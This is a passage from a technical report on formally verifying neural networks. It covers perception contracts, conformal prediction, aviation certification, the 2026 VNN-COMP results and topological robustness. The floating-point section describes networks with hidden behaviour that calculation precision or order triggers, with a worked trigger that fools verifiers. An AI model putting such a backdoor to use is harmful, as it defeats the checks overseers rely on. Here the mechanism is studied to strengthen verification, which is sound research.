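x′ = (ax + by + c)/(gx + hy + k) and y′ = (dx + ey + f)/(gx + hy + k)

in the other, where the nine coefficients depend on how the camera moved. This suits a runway, which is nearly flat, but it would misplace anything that stands above the surface, such as another aircraft. The method needs neither a generator nor a complex simulation. In a case study, it revealed that a runway classifier was vulnerable to camera motion. The paper still calls robustness to camera motion an open problem.

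### Perception contracts

Engineers can also limit the error in the perception network's estimates instead of describing the possible images. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and his colleagues developed this idea under the name "perception contracts". Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares it to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows that the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit.

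To see how to calculate such a limit, consider a simplified aircraft with no heading. Once a second, the controller moves it sideways by half its estimated distance from the centreline. If the estimate is wrong by e metres, the next position is

p′ = p − 0.5(p + e) = 0.5p − 0.5e

The aircraft is certain to stay within 10 metres of the centreline if |e| ≤ 20 − |p|. The controller can tolerate an error of 20 metres in the middle of the runway and 10 metres at its edge. The aircraft is certain to stay within 3 metres of the centreline if |e| ≤ 6 − |p|, which allows an error of only 3 metres at the edge of that strip. The calculation uses only the controller and the equations of motion, so it holds for any camera in any weather, as long as the error stays within the limit.

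Somebody still has to show that the perception network meets the contract, which again depends on the images it might receive. Mitra told Nautilus that his team gives a statistical guarantee for this part. His group had proved the safety of lane-tracking systems for cars and landing systems for aircraft. In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aeroplane later that year.

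### Conformal prediction and the racing car

Conformal prediction estimates an error limit from data and attaches a probability to it. An engineer records N runs of the system and notes the largest perception error in each. Using one number per run avoids treating the errors within a run as independent, which they aren't. The engineer then sorts these N numbers and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

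counting from the smallest, where α is the acceptable chance of exceeding the limit and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others, so it has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding the 95th. The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution and no model of the images. For a 95% limit, the engineer needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the formula asks for a position beyond the last one.

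*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) combines such limits with reachability analysis. Its main example is a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. The car uses LiDAR rather than a camera, measuring the distance to the walls in 21 directions. A neural network followed by a statistical filter then estimates how far the car is from its intended path. Ten times a second, the controller steers 15 degrees left or right.

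The estimates were worst near the corner, so a single limit for the whole track would have made the analysis too pessimistic everywhere else. Geng and colleagues instead divided the track into regions with separate limits and split the 5% chance of failure among them. The chance of exceeding any of the limits during a run is therefore at most 5%.

They generated 4,000 runs of five seconds each. They used 1,000 to choose the regions, another 1,000 to compute the limits and the remaining 2,000 for testing. The first two groups had to be separate, because limits computed on the runs used to choose the regions could be too low.

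The comparison method used limits that varied with time instead of position. The figures below are for the version of each method that gave the smallest area:

| | Limits by region | Limits by time |
|---|---|---|
| Total area of the computed position sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Smallest proved distance from a wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs within the error limits | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 212.5 hours | 195.5 hours |

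Dividing the track therefore increased the proved clearance by about a centimetre and reduced the area of the computed sets by half a percent, but took 9% more computing time. The reduction was larger in a second example, Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and a network estimates its position from a camera image. The computed sets were 21% smaller in total, but the analysis took 256 hours instead of 48.

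For the racing car, the proof guarantees that at least 95% of runs stay inside the computed sets, and therefore at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls. The proof doesn't cover the other 5%, but those runs don't necessarily end in a crash. The guarantee applies only to runs like the recorded ones, which all began in the same box of 0.2 by 1 metre.

In Mountain Car, Geng and colleagues blurred the images to test the method under changed conditions. The perception network had never seen blurred images in training, but the runs used to set the limits contained the same blur as the test runs. The experiment shows that the method can handle a network outside its training conditions if engineers measure its errors there, but it did not test conditions that change after the engineers have set the limits.

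Conformal methods can handle far larger camera movements than the MetaRoom proofs. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) evaluates a robot whose camera is randomly shifted by up to 1 millimetre and rotated by up to 1 degree on every axis at once. These limits are 100 and 4,000 times those in the MetaRoom proofs, but the result is a probability over random displacements rather than a guarantee for every displacement in the range.

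### Can a model of the world support a guarantee?

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. The taxiing study is a small example. Its world model is the generator and the equations of motion, and its specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway. Critics argue that the world model is the weakest part of the programme, because a proof within the model can't show that the model matches the world.

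The taxiing work supports the advocates in one important respect, because it puts the assumptions about images into a generator that other researchers can examine and replace. Five years after the original study, Akinwande and colleagues could measure that generator's errors on new images and build a better one. Verification also improved quickly, with the undecided share of the grey braking problem falling from 38.7% to zero in about two years. The generator doesn't have to be perfect, because a controller that tolerates large perception errors can also tolerate some inaccuracy in the generated images.

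The evidence favours the critics on the link between model and world. Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. Their training and test images came from simulators, so their accuracy figures compare one model with another. The taxiing scene was also about as simple as a camera scene can be, with 128 pixels and a stretch of painted runway. If a fuel truck were parked on the centreline, the proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover what the aircraft does, because the generator can't produce an image of a truck. Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind AI systems that act in much more complex surroundings, where a model could leave out far more.

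Engineers could use conformal prediction to connect the model to a real camera. They would record real runs and use them to estimate a limit on how much the controller's responses to real and generated images differ. The proof would then hold with a stated probability instead of with certainty. To reduce the chance of exceeding the limit to one in a million, they would need 999,999 recorded runs, all made under the conditions in which the aircraft will later operate.

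## An aircraft maintenance network and what aviation regulators accept as evidence

Engineers find it easier to write requirements for sensor readings than for camera images, because each reading measures something they already understand. Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment, trained networks that use such readings to estimate how long a bearing or similar part will last. It then worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to find out whether proofs about such a network could count towards its approval.

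### Three kinds of requirement

A part's remaining useful life is the time left before it needs repair or replacement. An airline that can estimate it doesn't have to replace parts at fixed intervals. Ladner and colleagues describe three convolutional networks that Collins supplied to the annual verification competition. Each takes a window of 400 to 800 recent readings from several sensors and returns one number, the estimated remaining life. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and use ReLU. Kirov and Rollini (2024) explain in *Benchmark* that the properties to verify are the estimator's engineering requirements stated mathematically.

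A robustness property starts from a recorded input x₀ in the test set. Between 2 and 16 of its readings may change by a set limit of 5% to 40%, and the estimate N(x) must stay close to the original one:

|N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ τ

Here τ is the largest change in the estimate that the engineer will tolerate. All the other readings stay fixed, so a verifier that splits input ranges has at most 16 to split instead of 400 or more. However, the proof doesn't cover a disturbance that affects every sensor at once, such as electrical interference.

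Monotonicity properties also start from a recorded input, but they shift readings in one direction only, by 5% to 20%. For readings that rise with wear, the requirement is

N(x) ≤ N(x₀) for every x between x₀ and the shifted input

so signs of heavier wear must never lengthen the estimate.

An if-then property needs no recorded input. It gives a range for each reading and the range the estimate must fall in when every reading is within its own range. For example, if vibration and temperature are both high throughout the window, the estimate must be below 50 hours. Wide ranges also include sequences that no real bearing would produce, such as a temperature that jumps from one limit to the other at every reading.

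None of this shows that the estimates are accurate. A network that output "500 hours" for every input would satisfy every robustness and monotonicity property, and it would violate an if-then property only if the required range excluded 500. Engineers therefore still have to compare the estimates with how long real parts last.

### Why a direction is easier to justify than a radius

Monotonicity has a mechanical justification. Wear doesn't reverse, so if a worn bearing vibrates more and nothing else has changed, stronger vibration can't mean a longer life. An engineer can defend this inequality without specifying a numerical value.

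A pixel radius has no such justification. Researchers often use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but nothing about cameras or roads makes 8/255 a better choice than 9/255. A robustness limit for a sensor falls between these two cases. If the manufacturer states that a sensor is accurate to within 5%, 5% is a sensible limit, but 40% needs another reason, such as the possibility that the sensor is starting to fail.

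The mechanical argument holds only if nothing else has changed. Vibration also rises with shaft speed, so a bearing can vibrate more at take-off than in cruise without being more worn. The property must therefore hold the flight phase fixed or apply to only one phase.

A monotonicity proof around one recorded input is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose a simplified network estimates the remaining hours from a single vibration reading v:

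N(v) = 500 − 50·ReLU(v − 2) + 80·ReLU(v − 5.5)

At v = 5 the estimate is 350 hours. A shift of up to 20% takes v as far as 6, and the estimate never exceeds 350 in that range, so the property holds. But the estimate drops to 325 hours at v = 5.5 and then rises to 340 at v = 6, so between those two points a worse bearing gets a longer estimate. The query at 5 doesn't reveal this fault because it compares each shifted input only with the starting point. A query starting at 5.5 would reveal it.

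To compare every pair of inputs, a verifier must either analyse two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of inputs, or prove that the slope never has the wrong sign. Until this year, the competition's specification language couldn't express a property that uses the same network twice. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version can, and the 2026 competition included monotonicity queries about the ACAS Xu networks.

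Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, wanted properties that hold over the whole input space, but replaced them with local properties at the points in the test set. They combined abstract interpretation with a simulation-based search for counterexamples. Their results supported the approach. However, they left to future work evidence that local properties can stand in for a global one and a bound on the error this introduces, so the claim about the whole input space still rests on a finite sample.

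Engineers can avoid part of this problem by choosing a model whose structure guarantees the property. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a jet engine estimator whose output is monotonic because it is computed as a cumulative sum. Nobody had yet run a solver on the estimator to check this argument from its design.

### What EASA and Collins concluded in 2023

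Regulators can't simply apply their existing software rules to a neural network. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers trace code back to requirements and measure how much of that code their tests exercise. Darren Cofer of Collins explained in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that this fails for neural networks because their weights don't correspond to individual requirements, and a few tests can exercise a whole network without revealing anything about unintended behaviour.

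Cofer divided the missing evidence into three parts. Generalisation concerns inputs that lie between the training examples, stability concerns small disturbances around an example, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the intended operating conditions. The competition's "robustness" properties test what he calls stability. He also gave an example from a Boeing collision-avoidance network, where a verifier found that the aircraft didn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

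EASA and Collins published their joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, in April 2023. "Learning assurance" is EASA's term for the planned work that gives confidence in a trained model, and formal methods prove properties mathematically. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the partners found that formal methods could help meet several of the agency's certification objectives, namely those on a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. They demonstrated this on the bearing estimator and used statistical methods to assess data quality. EASA called some formal methods an efficient means of compliance for a subset of its objectives.

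The report recommended no particular tool, and the partners concluded that formal methods needed further development before they could handle models with many inputs. A 2011 supplement to DO-178C already provided a way to use formal proof for conventional aviation software, so the difficulty was in applying it to neural networks.

Generalisation shows why the number of inputs matters so much. EASA has a separate objective for it, which calls for a measurable limit on a network's error on new data. Engineers usually estimate this statistically, but they can also derive one. Let f(x) be the true remaining life and a the nearest test input. If N changes by at most L hours per unit of distance, and f by at most K, then

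|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ |N(a) − f(a)| + (L + K)·|x − a|

Suppose the network's input is a single vibration reading, L = K = 50, and the error is at most 10 hours at every test input. If every possible reading is within 0.2 of a test input, the error is at most 30 hours everywhere. A verifier can prove L, but K has to come from knowledge of bearings. The formula also assumes that the readings determine the remaining life, but two bearings with identical readings can fail at different times.

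Covering a range of 10 units this densely takes 25 test inputs for one reading, 25⁵ (nearly 10 million) for five readings, and about 10⁵⁵⁹ for 400. Cofer's list of tools includes a related analysis of slopes between training points. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Arthur Clavière, also of Collins, later presented a formal method for bounding the error.

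### The position in 2025 and 2026

Aviation software is graded by the harm its failure could cause. Design assurance level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and levels B, C and D are for progressively less serious effects, down to minor ones. In 2023, Cofer thought that small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify even at level A. Applicants would need to justify the absence of unintended behaviour through formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing.

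Regulators have been more cautious. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) compares the European and American approaches. EASA would at first accept only models that engineers train offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. It handles early applications case by case, using the objectives in its 2024 guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods there as "being explored" as a means of compliance, alongside runtime monitors and automated generation of test data. EASA is also writing formal rules under task RMT.0742, and said this work would draw on MLEAP, a research project on generalisation and robustness that used the Collins report.

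SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are still drafting their joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their committee limited the first issue to level C and below and to models that don't change after training, so it won't cover a network at level A, however complete the proof. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

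The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap gives principles but no detailed certification rules, and an applicant agrees with the FAA on the evidence for a new technology through a document called an issue paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the joint standard focuses too much on how engineers develop a model and too little on the finished model. It wants measurements of the model itself, including its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input does). A verifier can bound sensitivity over a whole input set, so this is a natural place to use formal proof in an American application, though the FAA doesn't require it.

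The FAA has approved an issue paper for one Collins network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The issue paper settles how Collins can show compliance but does not approve a finished product. Collins and the FAA chose this network because the risk was low. It is a level D function that only gives advice, and a compact network replaces a slower algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues say Collins submitted the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. They mention no formal proof.

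Regulators therefore discuss and partly encourage formal proof, but don't require it. There seems to be no public record of either regulator approving a network mainly because of a formal proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025, but didn't link them to formal methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. In another FAA report, Paul, Prince and colleagues propose organising the evidence for a runway-alignment system as a structured argument from stated premises. A formal proof could support one of those premises, but the others would need their own evidence.

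Maintenance software on the ground is assessed differently. An airline can use health monitoring to replace some scheduled maintenance tasks, but *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* notes that this applies only to tasks that don't affect safety. The airline's authority checks that the algorithm is effective and reliable, but standards for assuring the analysis are still unfinished. The bearing estimator was a good subject for a first demonstration partly because a wrong estimate would do little harm. Errors would be more serious if the estimates were used in flight to inform pilots, which Collins is also considering.

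### How far away vision is

The 2026 competition included a second Collins network with about 1.2 million inputs, which matches a 640 × 640 pixel colour image (1,228,800 values). It has 1,500 to 3,000 times as many inputs as the maintenance networks but only 7 to 30 times as many parameters, because a convolutional network reuses its weights across the image. The organisers allowed six hours in total for the vision network's six queries, and also six hours in total for 62 maintenance queries. Fewer than half of the competing teams voted to put the vision benchmark in the main track.

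Faster verifiers would reduce the difference in computing time, but engineers would still have to define the requirements. No direction of change in a single pixel corresponds to "more wear", so requiring monotonicity in individual pixels makes no sense. An engineer could reasonably require that the estimated distance to a runway falls as the aircraft approaches, but checking this condition on the scene would take a model of the images, like the generators in the taxiing studies.

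In 2023, Cofer concluded that complex networks could not yet meet the learning-assurance objectives and suggested moving from "pixel space" to "scenario space". Engineers would describe scenes in a scripting language, render them as labelled images and measure which scenes the training data cover. This would help them find gaps in the data, but it is still a form of testing.

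## The 2026 verification competition: how much is proved and how far verifiers can be trusted

A regulator who accepts a formal proof about a network also has to trust the program that produced it. These programs, called verifiers, are complicated and can contain bugs. Their main public test is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. The organisers presented the results of the seventh round in Lisbon in July 2026.

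### Rules and results

Teams submit their verifiers, and the organisers run them on rented machines. Ladner and colleagues list three equally priced types of machine, one with many processor cores and two with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks come in ONNX, a standard file format, and the properties in VNN-LIB, a language for writing conditions on inputs and outputs. Related queries form a benchmark, which normally has a total time limit of six hours. That allows 20 seconds per query for a small text classifier and about 20 minutes for VGG-16.

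A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and count a negative total as zero.

Nobody knows the correct answer to most queries in advance. When tools give different answers, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample, and if it violates the property, the tools that reported a proof lose points. A tool that reports a false proof loses no points if no tool finds a counterexample.

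In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and 13 tools took part. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 16 regular benchmarks and seven tools for the year before. These are the 2026 results for eight of the tools:

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
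| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665.3 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 | 450.8 |

### Why 94% solved does not mean 94% safe

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries, but more than a third of its answers were counterexamples, so it proved the property in only 59% of the queries. On a benchmark of networks that recognise road signs, it found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the rest.

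The percentage solved also depends on which queries the benchmark's proposers choose. One benchmark uses the six image classifiers with certified training on which α,β-CROWN had finished 95% of its checks within 1,000 seconds. For the competition, the proposer picked 60 of these checks, deliberately including many that had been slow or had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them when given about six minutes for each.

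Other choices raise the percentage. Nearly a third of all queries come from safeNLP, a benchmark with two sentence classifiers that each have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 of these queries. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 46% of the whole track.

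Many of the larger networks are simplified versions of practical ones. The YOLO benchmark is based on a well-known object detector, but its proposers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and shrank the images to 52 × 52 pixels. VGG-16 is a full-size classifier with 138 million parameters, but its benchmark has only 18 queries, some of which allow just one pixel to change.

The teams competing in VNN-COMP also propose benchmarks and vote on them, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams support it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and the research group behind Vibecheck proposed three. Proposers must generate the queries from a random seed, which makes it harder to prepare for particular queries. But teams can still tune their tool's settings for each benchmark, and an engineer with a new network would not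 have settings tuned for it.

### How wrong answers come to light

Ladner and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the verdict is false or if a claimed counterexample is missing or fails the check. The totals don't separate these cases, so NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers may not all be false proofs. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers. Its developer says a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made the counterexamples invalid.

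NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors on safeNLP, and nnenum made 54 of its 58 there. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored about 140 points more and finished third instead of fourth. The loss was this small because a benchmark score can't fall below zero.

The organisers can catch more errors with queries whose answers are known. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which turns logic puzzles into networks, contains 50 properties that hold and 50 that don't. CORA's only wrong answer and all 14 of SuperSimple's came from this benchmark.

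The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench and designed some of its 60 queries to have a counterexample that standard attacks are unlikely to find. An unsound verifier might claim to prove such a query, which the known counterexample would disprove. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer of the competition on this benchmark. It solved the other 59 queries, but the penalty for the error put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53 with no errors. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

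In 2026 these benchmarks still relied on other tools to expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using the known answers directly.

The competition's ordinary scoring can count a failed search for counterexamples as a proof. SobolBox searches by sampling inputs and improving the most promising ones, and it can report a property as proved when it finds no counterexample. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded only two wrong answers. The properties it reported as proved may well be true, but SobolBox didn't prove them.

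On the vision-transformer benchmark, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. On CIFAR-100 images, ACT solved only 49 queries to α,β-CROWN's 160. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but its score of 200 isn't enough to establish that. The proposers of the transformer benchmark had removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably also have scored 200. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

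### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, a computer can't store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. As a result,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

so the order of additions matters. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

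An attacker can exploit this. Let t be the first of these sums, and suppose a network adds 1,000 × (1 − t) to one of its class scores. In exact arithmetic t is 1, so the added term is zero and a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can correctly prove the network robust. On a computer that adds in the first order, t is 0, so the class score rises by 1,000 and the network chooses that class for almost every image.

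*No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks with hidden behaviour of this kind, triggered by the precision or order of the calculations. These networks misled every verifier in its tests. Many verifiers guard against rounding errors in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With this method, adding in the first order puts t between 0 and 2, which includes the harmful value, but adding in the second order puts t at exactly 1 and misses it. To be safe, the verifier would have to cover every order the deployed system might use, which takes far more computation.

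Earlier attacks needed more specific conditions. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, Jia and Rinard's 2021 attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Also in 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding inside an optimisation solver that some verifiers call, a weakness that sound verifiers that propagate bounds don't have. In 2025, Shanmugavelu and colleagues showed that changing the order of operations alone can create adversarial inputs.

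For a network that nobody has tampered with, the risk is much smaller. Each single-precision operation typically adds an error of at most about one part in 17 million. If an engineer can show that rounding changes each class score by at most e, a proof that the correct class leads by more than 2e also covers the deployed network. Proving that bound for every input and every possible order of operations is the difficult part.

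Several recent projects address floating-point rounding. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that another computer has run a network correctly, combines limits derived from the floating-point standard with tighter ones based on measured errors. The tighter limits aren't guaranteed to hold for inputs outside the measured sample. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in proofs that use a limit on how fast a network's output can change. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a C program and analyzes its floating-point operations. Its 912 test problems include networks with up to 170,000 parameters, while VGG-16 has about 800 times as many.

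PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor. They entered it on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 but on a machine with one in 2026, so their claim may not cover all of its latest results. Engineers could also avoid floating-point numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* points to fixed-point arithmetic, where a verifier can bound the rounding error.

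### Two correct answers to one query

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. The worked network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between −1 and 1, has a maximum of 2, so the property y < 2.00005 is true and can be proved. But if the organisers allow an error of 0.0001 when they check counterexamples, they will accept x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y is 2, even though the property is true.

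Earlier competitions allowed this kind of tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers calculate its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none.

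Two tools can therefore both score with opposite answers to the same query. In an adaptive cruise control benchmark outside the regular track, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. The benchmark has 50 queries, so for at least one query they must have credited both a proof and a counterexample. None of the three tools lost points, which the tolerance rule would explain.

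Part of the problem was that the first version of VNN-LIB could not specify which kind of numbers a query used, so one tool could analyse the exact network while another analysed the rounded one. In *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), Roy, Antony and colleagues define a new version in which every query declares its number types, such as 64-bit floating point, and has a precise mathematical meaning. They used Agda, a proof assistant, to check that the definitions are consistent. All regular benchmarks in 2026 came with a version in the new language.

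But a query's meaning also depends on the network file, and the file format, ONNX, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. A precise query makes clear whether a verifier has answered the question, but the verifier may still ignore rounding.

### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

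Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. They call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that the programmer describes what the software should do and an AI model writes most of the code. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including zonotopes, branch and bound, and linear bounds with adjustable slopes. They think its method for splitting on a graphics processor may be new.

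Vibecheck had no recorded wrong answers in the regular track, while nnenum, an established tool from the same university, had 58. This counts against the assumption that generated code must be less reliable than code written by experts. Readers can accept Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples without trusting its code.

Many of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs concern properties that other verifiers also proved. This makes an error less likely, although tools that use the same techniques can share the same mistake. The clean record shows only that nobody found an error in Vibecheck's results on these queries. Soundness covers the infinitely many combinations of network and property that a verifier might be given, and the competition sampled 3,373 of them.

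Developers of hand-written verifiers usually rely on similar evidence. They may prove on paper that the method is sound, but a mistake in the code can still produce a false proof. A person is also less likely to have checked each line of generated code against the mathematics. If a small team can now write a competitive verifier in two months, engineers may soon have many more to choose from, and reading all their code will be impractical.

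### Proofs that a small program can check

Users don't have to trust a verifier if it supplies a proof that a much simpler program can check. An input that violates the property is its own proof, but to prove that a property holds, the verifier has to record why each case in its branch-and-bound search contains no counterexample.

For the worked network, with h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, the record of the three-case proof that y ≤ 2.5 could look like this:

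| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ ≤ 0 | ReLU(h₂) ≤ 0.5h₂ + 1, plus 0.5 times x₁ ≤ 1, plus 0.5 times −x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 | 2 times x₁ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ ≤ 1, plus x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker only has to confirm that the three cases cover every input, that no multiplier is negative and that the sums are correct. How the verifier chose the cases and multipliers doesn't affect the check. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so a verifier can record every completed case this way.

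This also removes the danger from rounding inside the verifier. If the verifier rounds a multiplier from 0.5 to 0.4999, the checker can calculate exactly what bound 0.4999 gives. That bound may be slightly worse, but it is still valid.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, produces proofs based on Farkas' lemma. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for these proofs in Imandra, which combines a programming language with a theorem prover. They expect the checker to help people use neural network verifiers inside larger formal proofs, where general-purpose solvers are already used.

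The main drawback is the size of the proof, which grows with the number of cases. Reluplex, for example, needed about 37,000 splits per network to prove property 1 for the ACAS Xu networks. With 300 ReLUs, each final case might need about 1,200 multipliers, so the proof would contain some 44 million numbers and take up about 350 MB. Checking it would take about half a billion multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds with ordinary arithmetic, though exact fractions take longer. Reluplex took hours to find each proof. This rough estimate leaves out the proofs of the limits on each ReLU's input, which the checker would also need. A modern verifier with tighter bounds would need fewer cases.

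ACT's vision-transformer answers would be harder to check, because lists of multipliers can prove only linear inequalities. The proof would also have to justify every linear bound on softmax and on the products in the attention layers. Even a checked proof about the network in exact arithmetic needs a margin for rounding in the deployed network.

The competition doesn't yet require any of this. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for properties that hold as a longer-term goal.

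## A classifier built on persistence diagrams: when topology yields a guarantee

The verifiers in the competition take a finished network and bound what it computes. A designer can instead compute a summary of the input that provably changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, then classify that summary with a network that can't magnify the change. Persistent homology produces such a summary, called the persistence diagram.

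### Components and loops at a growing threshold

Persistent homology starts with a set of points and a threshold t that grows from zero. It joins two points with an edge once t reaches the distance between them, and fills in a triangle once all three edges are present. The method records the values of t at which each component or loop appears and vanishes. A component vanishes when it merges with another, and a loop vanishes when triangles fill the hole inside it.

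For the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, no two corners are close enough to join while t is below 1, so there are four components. At t = 1 all four sides appear and connect the corners, so three of the four components vanish and a loop forms. The loop stays open until t reaches √2, the length of the diagonals, when the diagonals complete triangles that fill the square.

| Feature | Appears at | Vanishes at |
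|---|---|---|
| Three components | 0 | 1 |
| The remaining component | 0 | never |
| One loop | 1 | √2, about 1.414 |

The persistence diagram plots each feature as a point with these two values as coordinates. The difference between them is the feature's lifetime, which is 0.414 for the loop. Features with short lifetimes lie close to the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal.

### How far a diagram can move

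The bottleneck distance compares two diagrams by pairing each point in one with a point in the other, or with the nearest point on the diagonal line if it has no partner. The distance between paired points is the larger of the differences in their two coordinates, so a point's distance to the diagonal is half the feature's lifetime. Each way of pairing the points has a largest distance, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest of these largest distances over all possible pairings.

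Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved the theorem on which topological guarantees rest. They worked with functions instead of points. For a function f, the diagram D(f) tracks the components and loops of the region where f is at most t. Under mild conditions, for any two functions f and g,

bottleneck distance between D(f) and D(g) ≤ largest value of |f(x) − g(x)|

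A greyscale image is such a function, since it assigns a brightness to each pixel. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the diagram moves by at most ε, so the theorem covers every image in the perturbation ball.

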